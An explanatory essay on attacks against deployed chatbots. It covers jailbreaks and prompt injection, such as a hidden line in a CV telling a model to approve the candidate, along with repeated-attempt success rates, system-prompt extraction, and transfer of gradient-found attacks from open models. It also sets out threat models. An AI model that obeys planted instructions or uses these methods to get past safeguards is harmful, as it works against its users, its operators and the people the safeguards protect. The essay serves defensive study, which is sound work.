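# Attacks on deployed AI chatbots as a field of security research, and the case for studying attackers

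## What a chatbot service consists of and what counts as an attack on it

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Public chatbots from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it. People use these chatbots to write, look things up and program, and some chatbots can send messages or run software for their users. People who attack them may want help that the company forbids, somebody else's data, or a copy of the model. The study of these attacks is part of adversarial machine learning, the branch of computer security concerned with deliberately making learning systems fail. A long-held belief in computer security is that only people who study how systems break can defend them. Whether this is true of chatbots depends partly on what a chatbot service consists of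 and what counts as breaking it.

### The parts of a service

The provider trains and runs the language model, the operator builds a service on it, and the user talks to that service. OpenAI is both the provider and the operator of ChatGPT. When an airline puts an assistant on its website, the airline is the operator and usually rents the model from a separate provider.

The language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, from the text so far, then adds that token to the text and predicts again. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, explains that developers usually train a model first on raw text from the internet, then on a much smaller set of good answers that people wrote, and finally with reinforcement learning, which strengthens the kinds of answer that people prefer.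 Refusal training, in which the developer rewards the model for declining certain requests, happens in the later stages. It makes the model likely to refuse those requests but doesn't guarantee it, so one can only measure how often the model refuses. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that on a set of test requests designed to get past refusals and obtain hacking help, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

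Before a conversation starts, the operator gives the chatbot instructions called the system prompt, which the user usually can't see. The system prompt describes the assistant's job and sets limits, for example that the airline's assistant discusses only flights. Many operators treat their system prompts as trade secrets, though Anthropic publishes system prompts for its Claude models. A system prompt can also include safety instructions. Anthropic reports in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that the safety instructions on claude.ai, its chat service, improved the handling of harmful requests.

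A chatbot service also includes safety classifiers, separate models that judge whether a request or an answer is harmful. OpenAI's image service uses a monitor to check the input text and pictures and then the finished picture, and either check can stop the process. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that work on activations, the numbers computed inside the network, and can intervene partway through the computation. Every classifier needs a threshold, and a cautious one also blocks some harmless requests. Anthropic calls this extra range of blocked requests a safety margin. It set a wider margin for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models and accepted more false refusals as a result.

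Most services also give the model text that neither the operator nor the user typed. One common source is retrieval, in which the software searches a collection for passages related to the user's question and joins them with the question into a single prompt, as the software developer Willison (2024) explains in *Accidental prompt injection against RAG applications*. Tools add more text when the model's output sets off a web search or some other action and the result comes back to the model. This cycle repeats, and people call a system that works this way an agent. Memory adds details kept from earlier use. According to OpenAI's description of ChatGPT's browser memories, which Willison quotes, the service keeps key details from pages the user has visited and draws on them in later chats.

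Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of research on robustness, sort defences by their place in this chain: a filter on the input, the system prompt, training, control of the model while it generates, and a filter on the output. Their list leaves out defences based on the user's account. For example, OpenAI has Astra refuse a broader range of risky requests from accounts it rates as higher risk. Vassilev and colleagues describe how a provider can also use its logs to spot attempted attacks, then ban the user or fix the weakness. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, expects attackers to need several tries, so a run of failed tool calls in the logs may reveal an attack early.

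Someone who gets past the model has therefore not necessarily got past the service. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that its jailbreak tests cover only the model, without the classifiers that surround it in production.

### One stream of text

The model receives most of the content from these parts as one continuous sequence of tokens. Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that summarises email. A user asks about the latest message, in which a supplier moves a meeting to Thursday and asks for a reply in French. The model receives roughly the following, in this order.

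| What the text contains | Who wrote it |
|---|---|
| Instructions to summarise email briefly and keep to office matters | The operator |
| A note that this user likes short paragraphs | The memory software, from the user's earlier chats |
| A request to summarise the latest email | The user |
| The email: the meeting moves to Thursday, please reply in French | The supplier, a stranger to the operator |
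| The summary, as far as it has got | The model |

The supplier meant the remark about French for the human reader, but the model may still write its summary in French, because a stranger's request and an operator's instruction both reach it as tokens and it bases its predictions on all of them.

Providers put special markers called role tags around each stretch of text to show whether it comes from the operator, the user, a tool or the model itself. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) write that the tags should convey a ranking in which the system prompt outranks the user, and the model should treat text from a tool as information, never as a command. OpenAI uses a similar order, in which every instruction has an authority level and the model should follow the higher one when two conflict.

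But the tags are only more tokens in the stream, and Ye and colleagues found that writing style outweighs them in how a model internally represents text. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state, on identical web text inside different tags, so that it could learn only from the tags. They then tested it on a conversation about gardening in the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct tags, the probe gave passages of the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% with no tags and 85% when the researchers tagged the whole conversation as the user's words. This was a single conversation, but the pattern held at larger scale in several models, where text in the style of a user registered mostly as user text even when it was tagged as tool output.

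*LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) compares this fault with one in the old telephone network, where control signals travelled on the same line as voices and a caller could imitate them by whistling. Phone companies fixed it in the 1980s by moving the signals to a separate channel. Databases had a similar fault, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries prevent this by settling in advance what is command and what is data, so that the database never executes the data. David C doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent, because they have no internal distinction between commands and data and only predict the next token.

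That may be too pessimistic, or at least premature. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) devised the first formal measure of the separation and found that every model they tested did badly on it. Careful prompting and extra training either helped little or made the models less useful. A year later, *ASIDE* (2025) proposed changing the architecture itself to use different embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for tokens inside a model) for instructions and for data, which improved separation even without dedicated safety training. Ordinary training has also improved a lot since 2024. In OpenAI's tests with an automated attacker, the share of planted instructions that its models resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. About two in a thousand still worked, and the improvement is a learned behaviour that somebody has to keep testing,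 whereas a parameterised query guarantees the separation.

### Attacks, accidents and borderline cases

A vulnerability is a weakness that somebody could use to make a system fail. An exploit is a worked-out way of using it, such as a particular text. An attack is a deliberate attempt to make the system fail for the attacker's own purposes, whether or not it succeeds. In David C's example, a recruiter's software uses a model to score CVs, and the vulnerability is that the model may treat a line in a CV as an instruction. The exploit is a hidden line with an instruction to approve the candidate. The attack begins when a candidate submits that CV in the hope of getting an interview.

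The same vulnerability can cause trouble without an attacker. Willison describes a demonstration chatbot that answered questions using the documentation for one of his programs. When asked about the meaning of life, it replied as a witty gerbil, because its search had found nothing relevant and had returned release notes containing an example prompt about playing a gerbil. Willison called this an accidental attack, but nobody sought the result, so it was an accident, like the summary in French, and not an attack.

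Accidents of this sort are reliability problems because they happen to ordinary users, while security deals with failures that someone is trying to cause. Vassilev and colleagues therefore leave plain inaccuracy out of their taxonomy. The same fix may address both kinds of failure, but how often a failure occurs in ordinary use matters less for security. If a chatbot goes wrong in one ordinary conversation out of a million, the operator may decide to tolerate it, but an attacker who finds the input responsible can send it repeatedly.

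Real users are not always easy to classify. Someone writing a thriller who asks the chatbot to play a poisoner, and is surprised to receive a usable recipe, has caused a failure by accident. Someone who has just met with a refusal and tries the same scene to see whether the refusal goes away is making an attack, even if only out of curiosity, because the definition requires a deliberate search for a failure but not malice. (Vassilev and colleagues list role-play among the standard attack techniques.) The provider may see identical text in both cases, which is one reason safeguards catch innocent people.

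Xu and colleagues include the search in their formal definition of a jailbreak. It starts with a harmful request P that the model would normally refuse. The attacker transforms P into a new prompt T(P), and the model returns an answer R. The jailbreak succeeds if Judge(R, P) = true, meaning a judge finds that R fulfils the intent of P. The judge compares R with P rather than T(P) because the disguised prompt may look nothing like the original request.

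A yes-or-no verdict on whether an attack succeeded can be disputed even when both sides agree that one was attempted, as happened in June 2026. A hacker who goes by Pliny the Liberator published screenshots of what they presented as a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, with material on subjects that included chemistry and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak, because a true one would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful assistance.

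A chatbot can also harm a user who is not attacking it. OpenAI tests Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the danger but the whole conversation does. If a person in distress receives a damaging answer, that is a reliability failure and not an attack, even though the consequences may be worse than those of most jailbreaks. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, draws a related distinction between harm from the assistant's own errors and harm from following a harmful instruction. This does not match the distinction between reliability failures and attacks, because a model may follow a harmful instruction without any exploit, as when a person openly asks for something forbidden and gets it at the first attempt.

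Vassilev and colleagues define red teaming as a structured testing effort, often with adversarial methods, to find flaws in an AI system. A researcher contracted to do this makes the same technical attacks as an attacker would, and the owner's permission determines only whether they are legitimate. Anthropic similarly says that when security professionals want Claude's help testing other people's systems, what matters is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". But a classifier cannot check a contract, and Anthropic expected Fable 5 to block such work until the company had better ways to limit access to people it knows to be trustworthy.

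### Jailbreak and prompt injection

People often say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, and Willison (2024), who coined the term "prompt injection", has complained about this. He defines jailbreaking as subverting a model's built-in safety filters, while prompt injection requires an application that combines a developer's trusted text with untrusted text from elsewhere.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are easier to tell apart by who attacks and who is harmed. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who gets the model to do something its provider has forbidden. The harm falls on outsiders, such as the targets of a fraud. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who may never talk to the chatbot, but who writes a web page or email that the model later follows as an instruction. The victim is often the user, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, for instance when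 a planted line makes an assistant pass on private data, but in the case of the doctored CV it is the operator.

NIST and OpenAI use "prompt injection" more broadly. They call it "direct" when the user tries to override higher-ranking instructions and "indirect" when the attack comes from a third party. By their definition, a customer who persuades the airline's assistant to ignore its system prompt is carrying out a direct injection. The case resembles a jailbreak because the attacker is the user, and an injection because the victim is the airline. It does not fit entirely in either category, whatever it is called.

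The wording of an attack also does not show whether it is a jailbreak or an injection, because the text a user types as a jailbreak can also be placed on a web page for someone else's assistant to read. The distinction matters to the provider because suspending the user's account stops a jailbreaker, but after an injection it would punish the victim without stopping the attacker.

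## The argument for studying attackers, premise by premise

People who believe that only those who study attacks can defend a system often mean that defenders must know how their systems can fail under attack, and that people must have tried hard to break a defence before anyone relies on it. Some also mean that researchers who find an attack should publish it. It is possible to hold one of these three claims without the others. For example, a provider could read everything known about jailbreaks and build its safeguards accordingly, yet never hire a red team or publish anything.

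The claim about knowledge rests on five premises:

1. Designers do not see the flaws in their own designs.
2. Attackers search for failures, while ordinary users only run into them by chance.
3. One successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation shows that a system is secure.
4. Hostile people will search whether or not defenders do.
5. Defenders can turn what they find into better defences.

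If all five premises are true, a defender who doesn't look for weaknesses will still have them, and will probably learn of them from an attacker.

The claim about testing requires the premise that knowing the old attacks tells a defender too little about a new defence. In *Why I attack*, Carlini (2024), a researcher who has broken many published defences, argues that no standard set of attacks can settle whether a defence works, because what matters is whether it withstands an attack designed for it. The claim also requires testers skilled enough that their failure to break a defence is evidence that it works. The claim about publication requires the premise that defenders gain more than attackers when a method becomes public, and whether they do varies from one weakness to the next.

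### Designers and their own flaws

The first premise is old in cryptography. Schneier (1998) told amateur inventors of ciphers in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, that anybody, expert or not, "can create an algorithm that he himself can't break". Making one that nobody else can break is hard, and he saw no way to show that someone had done so except years of analysis by the best cryptographers. The writer Cory Doctorow later named the remark Schneier's law, though Schneier points out in *Schneier's Law* that Charles Babbage had described the same overconfidence in 1864.

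Schneier grants that amateurs sometimes design strong ciphers, but says it is a mistake for designers to treat their own failure to break a cipher as evidence that it is strong. That failure is weak evidence because designers normally block the attacks they think of, so the remaining flaws are mostly ones they didn't think of.

Schneier's experience suggests that designers need to study attacks themselves, rather than rely on outsiders to find faults for them to fix. *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis* describes a client who left the analysis to Schneier's firm. He called himself a designer, not an analyst, and had no experience of analysing ciphers. The firm broke his cipher in a day, then broke his repaired version in two days. When Schneier's own team designed a cipher called Twofish, they spent more than 1,000 hours attacking it, including simplified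 versions of it. He thought they could not have done so if the whole team had not already broken many other ciphers.

These anecdotes come from a man who sold cryptographic analysis for a living, and from a field where a design is a short mathematical object that an expert can read in full. A chatbot's provider is in a worse position. A language model's behaviour comes from training, so the provider has no complete design to inspect. The results of outside testing are at least consistent with the premise. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, records vulnerabilities in every system the institute has examined.

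### What it means to search

Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, distinguishes reliability from security. A program that only has to survive random errors runs on what he calls Murphy's computer. Writing one that must face an intelligent opponent is "programming Satan's computer", a phrase he borrows from Anderson and Roger Needham.

Someone who keeps trying can get past a safeguard that rarely fails. Suppose each try has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and the tries are independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* tries is then 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. That is about 0.1% for ten tries, about 63% for 10,000, and over 99% for 50,000. Making 10,000 tries by hand would be tedious, but an attacker can automate them.

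Attackers also learn between tries. A refusal may show which part of a request caused it, and a partly successful answer shows which approach is promising. An attacker with a 1 in 10,000 chance per try has about a 33% chance of succeeding at least once in 4,000 tries. If learning doubles the per-try chance after every 1,000 tries, that rises to about 78%. Once a method works, the attacker can usually reuse it, so the next success takes far less effort than the first.

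Detection lowers an attacker's chance of success. If the provider has a 1% chance of noticing each failed try and bans the account when it does, an account lasts about 100 tries on average, and the chance of getting through before the ban falls to about 1%. With 100 accounts, the attacker's chance returns to roughly 63%. Bans therefore make accounts, rather than tries, the attacker's main constraint, and they help only to the extent that new accounts are hard to get.

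Real measurements don't follow the formula exactly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the security firm Gray Swan's results for one, ten and 100 attempts. VentureBeat gives Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface, and *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a comparison that includes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The last column below shows what the formula predicts from the single-attempt success rate.

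| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, without added safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |

The measured figures rise more slowly, probably because some targets are much harder than others. If an attack worked one time in ten on half of all targets and never on the rest, a single attempt would succeed 5% of the time on average and ten attempts about 33% of the time. These rates are close to the figures for Opus 4.5. Even with unlimited attempts, the success rate would never exceed 50%.

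In these tests, the simple formula overstates what repeated attempts alone achieve. That should reassure defenders only somewhat, because a real attacker can often drop a resistant target and pick an easier one. The table also shows why a success rate means little without the number of attempts. Carlini makes this point about image classifiers in *The Adversarial Mind*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview: a classifier that is right 70% of the time under attack looks respectable to its builder, but an attacker can beat it in about four tries.

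### Why a clean record proves so little

Herley (2016), a researcher at Microsoft, turned the third premise into a formal argument in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*. He points out that calling something secure means claiming that certain bad things will never happen to it. The claim is false if one of them happens, but a year without incident doesn't prove it true, because the bad thing may just not have happened yet. Herley used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, but nobody would conclude from this that such passwords are safe.

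The same caution applies to good test results. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in any of 129 test scenarios. Even if these were a random sample of the attacks it will meet, the result would be compatible with a true success rate as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence. They are not a random sample, because attackers choose what to send. After about 6,000 attempts at a public prompt injection challenge failed, Willison (2026) took this as a sign that training had made such attacks much harder. He still advised against deploying a system in which one success could do irreversible damage, because somebody with a better method might get through.

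A mathematical proof that no attack can succeed does not make studying attackers unnecessary, because the proof covers only a model of the system, under stated assumptions about the attacker. *Guarantees in Security* (Böhme, 2024) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which consists of 8,700 lines of code. In 2013 its developers proved, in 200,000 lines, that it kept secrets from programs that should not see them. Four years later researchers found Spectre, an attack on the way processors run instructions ahead of time. Spectre worked even though the proof was correct, because it recovers secrets from tiny differences in timing, which the proof had not covered.

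Proofs are still useful. The proof for seL4 excluded every attack that fitted its assumptions, which is far more than testing could have done. Herley points out that if a proof assumes that attackers *cannot* do something and they can, a successful attack will expose the error. Somebody has to find that attack, and the defender would prefer it to be someone friendly. So defenders still have to search for attacks, but only for ones that violate the proof's assumptions.

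For chatbots, the first difficulty is saying what the proof should establish. Böhme stresses that engineers must replace a broad aim, such as keeping a secret, with something a machine can check, and that an attacker may defeat the aim while satisfying the check. It is fairly easy to make "keep this memory separate from that program" precise, but harder to do so for "give no meaningful help with a poisoning." Even Xu and colleagues' formal definition of a jailbreak leaves the decision to a judge.

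Secure design is a better alternative to studying attacks than proof is. A web developer who uses parameterised queries does not need to know every trick of SQL injection. Something similar may be true of some AI agents. VentureBeat reports tests in which prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment with no added safeguards. Good design can therefore spare most people who build on a system from studying attacks, but not everyone. Whoever designed the parameterised query had to understand how injection works, and only attacks on the coding environment could show how well its restrictions held. The claim about knowledge is therefore true only in a weaker form, which is that somebody on the defending side, though not every defender, must know how the system breaks.

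Herley's argument also creates a problem for the people who like to use it, because it applies to the claim that defenders must study attacks. No evidence can refute a claim that something is necessary for security. Refuting it would require a system that lacks the thing and will never suffer a bad outcome, and nobody can observe that a system never will. If a company ignored attack research for ten years and nothing went wrong, a believer could always answer that the company had only been lucky so far.

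This is a reason to doubt that the case is obvious. Herley's remedy is to state when a security measure should make a visible difference, then check whether it does. For instance, one could test whether equally skilled attackers take longer to break chatbots whose builders study attacks than chatbots whose builders don't. The claim that they do could turn out to be false. It is also more modest than the slogan, because it allows that other defenses might work too.

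Herley also warns that security measures tend to pile up, because people can always cite a new attack to justify adding a measure but can never show that an old one is unnecessary. A chatbot's users would notice this as false refusals.

### Whether anyone hostile is looking

A weakness does no harm if nobody looks for it, so the case also depends on the fourth premise, that hostile people will search anyway. The best evidence for this is that separate people find the same weaknesses. Carlini and his colleagues worked out how to copy part of a language model by sending queries to the company that hosts it, and they copied part of OpenAI's ChatGPT model for a few hundred dollars. A week after they published, another group published the same attack, which it had found independently. The second group were researchers too, or at least they published what they had. But if two groups can find a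 method within a week of each other, it is easy to imagine a third finding it and saying nothing.

Herley is sceptical of the general principle. He argues that not everything that can happen does, whereas security textbooks often assume that attackers will use any means they can. Attacks take money and effort, criminals prefer those that require the least, and many weaknesses go unused for years.

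This objection was stronger when searching took a skilled person's time. In April 2026 Willison quoted the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who expected AI agents to change the economics of finding exploits within months. Agents have already been trained on the published types of bug, can check by themselves whether an exploit works, and can keep searching indefinitely. Ptacek was writing about ordinary software, where success is easy to check. It can be harder to tell whether a chatbot's answer about chemistry is correct, so automated jailbreaking may take longer to become easy. For prompt injection the check is often simple, such as whether the agent sent an email.

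The premise is most likely to hold for the large public chatbots, which are worth attacking for many reasons. A small firm's booking assistant may never attract a determined attacker. But if the firm rents its model from a big provider, an attack developed against the provider's own chatbot may also work on the assistant.

### From a weakness to a better defence

Knowing about a weakness does little for defenders unless they can act on it, and in several of Carlini's cases they could. He and his colleagues showed that for under a hundred dollars they could buy expired web domains from which AI developers still downloaded training images, and put their own images there. They warned the maintainers of the image lists, who added checks on the files before the attack became public. OpenAI changed its interface before the paper on copying models came out. It also had 90 days to deal with an attack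 that made ChatGPT reveal text from its training data.

The strongest evidence against the premise also comes from Carlini. Researchers had spent about ten years trying to stop tiny changes to a picture from fooling image classifiers. In a remark that Willison quoted in September 2024, Carlini said they had written more than 9,000 papers and made very little progress, although the faults were easy to find. He told people working on language models that their problem was harder and that they might have less time. If a decade of attacks on a simpler system led to almost no working defences, attacks on chatbots may not lead to them either. Critics of ordinary software security have long made a similar argument, that finding and patching holes one at a time never produces a sound system.

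Carlini's successes, however, were repairs to conventional software around the model, such as an interface or a list of links. The failures, in the 9,000 papers, concerned what a network had learned, which nobody can edit like a line of code. On this reading, attack research reliably improves the software around a model but may do little for the model itself.

Recent results for chatbots are better than that reading would predict. The AI Security Institute found that for some kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the Institute, says the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours. He credits the engineering effort that companies put into their defences. Capability scores explained only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance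 (R² = 0.097). Prompt injection has become harder too. In Gray Swan's test, the success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

Seven hours is still not long for a determined attacker, and Davies's team broke every system it tried. These figures also do not isolate how much attack research contributed, because companies were spending money on many things. Still, it is hard to see how anyone could train a model to resist jailbreaks, or measure whether the training had worked, without a supply of jailbreaks.

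In Böhme's account of how attacks should lead to improvement, the defender of a broken system should repair both the system and the method used to judge it safe, then look for the next break. If an attack gets past a chatbot's safety classifier, blocking that one text is only the narrowest repair. Finding out why the tests before release missed the attack may prevent many others.

### Carlini's motives and the dispute over Glaze

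Carlini's essay is unusual in saying that he attacks systems mainly because he enjoys puzzles. People who want above all to do good, he writes, become public defenders or work in homeless shelters. He also thinks the work is important, because nobody can fix a fault without knowing about it, and he says few others want to do it. By his count, he had co-written more attacks on defences against doctored images than everyone else in the field combined. In the podcast interview, he later limited that claim to defences of image classifiers up to about the previous year. Even the narrower claim should worry anyone who trusts published defences, because it suggests that many went untested unless Carlini and his colleagues happened to take an interest.

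Carlini wrote the essay after somebody forwarded him messages that Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, had posted on a public chat server with 15,000 members. According to Carlini, Zhao believes that Carlini does not care about improving security. Carlini had broken several of the defences Zhao's group had published. The latest was Glaze, which makes small changes to an artist's pictures so that an image generator trained on them fails to learn the style. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando, Carlini and Tramèr removed much of this protection by adding random noise to a picture and letting an image model fill in the details again.

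The dispute is less about whether to study attacks than about what to conclude from them. In a reply on the Glaze website, Zhao's group thanked the four for testing the tool rigorously and for warning them before publication, and released an improved version in response. The group took the paper to mean that imperfect protection is worse than none, and answered that spam filters and virus scanners are also imperfect but still useful. It added that artists were suffering harm every day, understood that the tool might fail one day, and could treat their pictures again after each update. The group had never promised more than this, and Glaze's own description states that the tool is not a permanent solution.

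Carlini's answer depends on whether anyone can repair the damage. A company can fix its website and protect every visitor from then on, but an artist can't recall the copies of a published picture that other people have saved, and anyone who has one only needs to wait for an attack that works. On his view, each day of delay would have led more artists to rely on a broken tool, so the attack had to be published quickly. He seems to be right about this. The comparison with spam filters doesn't help the other side much, because an updated filter protects the next message, while an updated Glaze can't protect a picture that somebody has already downloaded. The tool may still have been useful in the meantime, since not everyone who copies a style will bother to remove the protection. A year later, *LightShed* described another attack that works on Glaze.

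The exchange also contains a small example of Schneier's law. Zhao's group first tested the new attack using their own version of the code, and reported that it often damaged the pictures badly. After the attackers sent the original code, the group added to its reply that the original produced better pictures than their version had.

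## Threat models: stating who the attacker is and what they can do

The dispute over Glaze is partly about whether the tool has to stop only casual copyists or also people willing to run a published attack. Security engineers settle such questions in a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget.

### Goal, knowledge, access and budget

The goal is what the attacker wants, stated precisely enough to tell whether they got it. Knowledge is what they know about the system and its defences, and access is what they can send to it, see of it and change in it. The budget covers money, time, computing power, accounts and attempts. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020), which draws on the team's own attacks on deployed systems with millions of users, describes threat modelling as working out who might want to abuse a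 system, what they can do, how they might do it and how large the overall risk is.

NIST's taxonomy, whose official number is AI 100-2, supplies standard terms for most of this. For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues list four goals:

- availability breakdown, which means disrupting the service for other people
- integrity violation, which means making the system produce what the attacker wants instead of what it should
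- privacy compromise, which means obtaining confidential information
- misuse enablement, which means getting past the owner's restrictions on use

A jailbreak used to get forbidden help is misuse enablement, while the CV with a hidden instruction is an integrity violation. The taxonomy also lists four attacker capabilities: query access (sending requests to the model), resource control (changing documents or web pages that the model will read), training data control (altering what the model learns from) and model control (altering the model's parameters). The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box (everything) through gray-box to black-box (little or nothing). The taxonomy has no category for budget, though it includes a warning that current evaluations may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck can find.

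### The risk of a defence

Once the goal, knowledge and access are fixed, the risk of a defence D against attackers with budget B is

R(D, B) = max Pr[A reaches the goal against D],

where the maximum runs over every attacker A who has the stated knowledge and access and spends at most B. "Attacker" here means a whole strategy, including any repeated tries. The formula takes a maximum because attackers choose their methods. An average would describe somebody who picked a method at random.

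*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) uses nearly the same form for the aims of people who break encryption or remove watermarks, with a limit B on cost. It also requires the result to stay close to the original, since removing a watermark is pointless if it ruins the picture. The equivalent condition for a jailbreak is that the answer must be actually useful, and this belongs in the definition of the goal.

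Nobody can calculate this maximum for a chatbot, because nobody can go through every text an attacker might write. What testers can do is try a list L of known attacks. If the attacker could afford every attack on the list, then

max over L ≤ R(D, B),

because the attacks on the list are only some of those the attacker could use. A score on a fixed list is thus a lower bound on the risk. If the best attack on the list works 30% of the time, the risk is at least 30% and could be 100%. A longer list can raise the bound but never lower it. An upper bound would take a proof, and Vassilev and colleagues note that the machine learning algorithms in wide use have no security proofs of the kind that cryptographers rely on.

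Published scores are often lower still, because they average over the list. Suppose a list holds 200 methods for obtaining the same forbidden answer, and two always work while the rest never do. The average success rate is 1%, but anyone who knows one of those two gets the answer every time.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), fixed attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time against two prompt-injection defences, while a search that adapted to each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time.

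Researchers disagree about how large a budget to assume. Nasr and colleagues give their attackers plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all, and they do not count a defence as secure if a cluster of processors can beat it in a day. Evtimov and colleagues prefer the work factor, an older idea from computer security, by which a defence succeeds if it makes an attack cost more than it is worth. The two views are compatible if we treat R as a curve that rises with B. The provider should look at the curve where B is very large for help with a biological weapon, and mostly at the part below the price of the shoes for a fraudulent refund on a pair of shoes.

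### Kerckhoffs's principle

Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) that a military cipher should be secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Designers are often tempted to assume that the attacker lacks this knowledge. The second of his six requirements is that the system must not depend on secrecy and could fall into the enemy's hands without causing trouble. By "system" he meant the tables, code books and machines that people use to encipher a message. The key does have to stay secret, and his third requirement is that the correspondents can remember it without written notes and change it whenever they like.

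He reasoned that if many officers need the code book, the enemy may capture it in any battle where one of them fights, even if every officer is loyal. He recalled that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his countrymen retake Lérida and Mequinenza.

Claude Shannon, whose *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) set out a general mathematical theory of the subject, put the principle more bluntly as "The enemy knows the system" (quoted in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, a page on Tel Aviv University's website).

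A threat model may treat a key as secret, unlike a design, because few people need to know the key and they can replace it in minutes. If they choose it at random, they can also calculate how many guesses an attacker will need. They can't calculate this for a design, because it consists of choices that another engineer might well guess, and replacing it can take years. In the formula, the attacker may choose a strategy to suit the design but must choose it before learning the key, so the probability includes the chance of guessing the key.

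Kerckhoffs also rejected the argument that a cipher need only hold out for three or four hours because orders soon go out of date. He replied that once the enemy has deciphered one message, they can instantly read every later message in the same key. The same objection applies to the seven hours that Davies's team at the AI Security Institute needed for a jailbreak, because an attacker with a reusable method needs those hours only once.

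### Hidden prompts and undisclosed classifiers

Chatbot operators have good reason to assume that attackers know the system prompt. The prompt is part of the model's input throughout a conversation, and the model can repeat it. In research that Vassilev and colleagues cite, a small fixed set of questions recovered more than 60% of the prompts for some combinations of model and test set. Software can compare each answer with the prompt and block a leak, but nobody has yet shown that this works reliably. Operators should therefore keep anything that would be harmful if made public out of the prompt, such as a password or the largest discount the assistant may offer.

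An undisclosed safety classifier is harder to learn about because the attacker never interacts with it directly, but each blocked request gives the attacker some information about where the classifier's boundary lies. Classifiers can also be attacked, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that they may fail on the same inputs as the model they guard. A classifier is only weakly similar to a key. A provider can change it by retraining it or moving its threshold, but a retrained classifier usually behaves much like the old one, whereas a new random key has nothing in common with the last.

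Secrecy still makes attacks harder. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's spam detection, which combines several layers of checks and delays its verdict. A spammer therefore gets little feedback on what went wrong. A chatbot can't delay every answer, but its provider can limit the number of queries and publish less about its safeguards, though these measures also somewhat hinder honest developers and researchers.

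A provider may keep its classifiers secret, provided it measures their risk against testers who know all about them. Any benefit from the secrecy then adds to the measured protection, and a leak doesn't invalidate the measurement. Relying on the secrecy itself is a mistake. Evtimov and colleagues point out that attackers have consistently beaten defences with high benchmark scores when they knew how those defences worked.

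### What different attackers can see

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model.

| Access | What the attacker can see | Who typically has it |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The model's design, parameters and internal states | Anyone, if the weights are public; otherwise some of the provider's staff, testers it trusts, and thieves |
| Black-box with scores | The output and the probabilities of the possible tokens | Developers, where the provider's programming interface returns these numbers |
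| Black-box with text only | The answer | Ordinary users of a chat service |

White-box access lets the attacker calculate gradients, which show how a small change to each part of the input would raise or lower a chosen output, such as the probability that the answer begins by agreeing to help. An attacker who sees scores can't calculate gradients directly but can try a change and see whether agreement became slightly more likely. An attacker who sees only text may get one refusal after another without knowing which attempt came closest.

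An attacker who plants an instruction on a web page often can't see the chatbot's answer, because it goes to another person. But they can open an account on the same service and test the attack there, so a threat model should assume they have at least text-only access.

When a developer publishes a model's parameters, known as open weights, anyone who downloads them has model control. They can train the model further until it stops refusing, so they don't need a jailbreak. They can also use it to prepare attacks on other models. As Vassilev and colleagues explain, some texts that researchers found using an open model's gradients also worked on closed models, so even an attacker with text-only access to the target can benefit from white-box access to a similar model.

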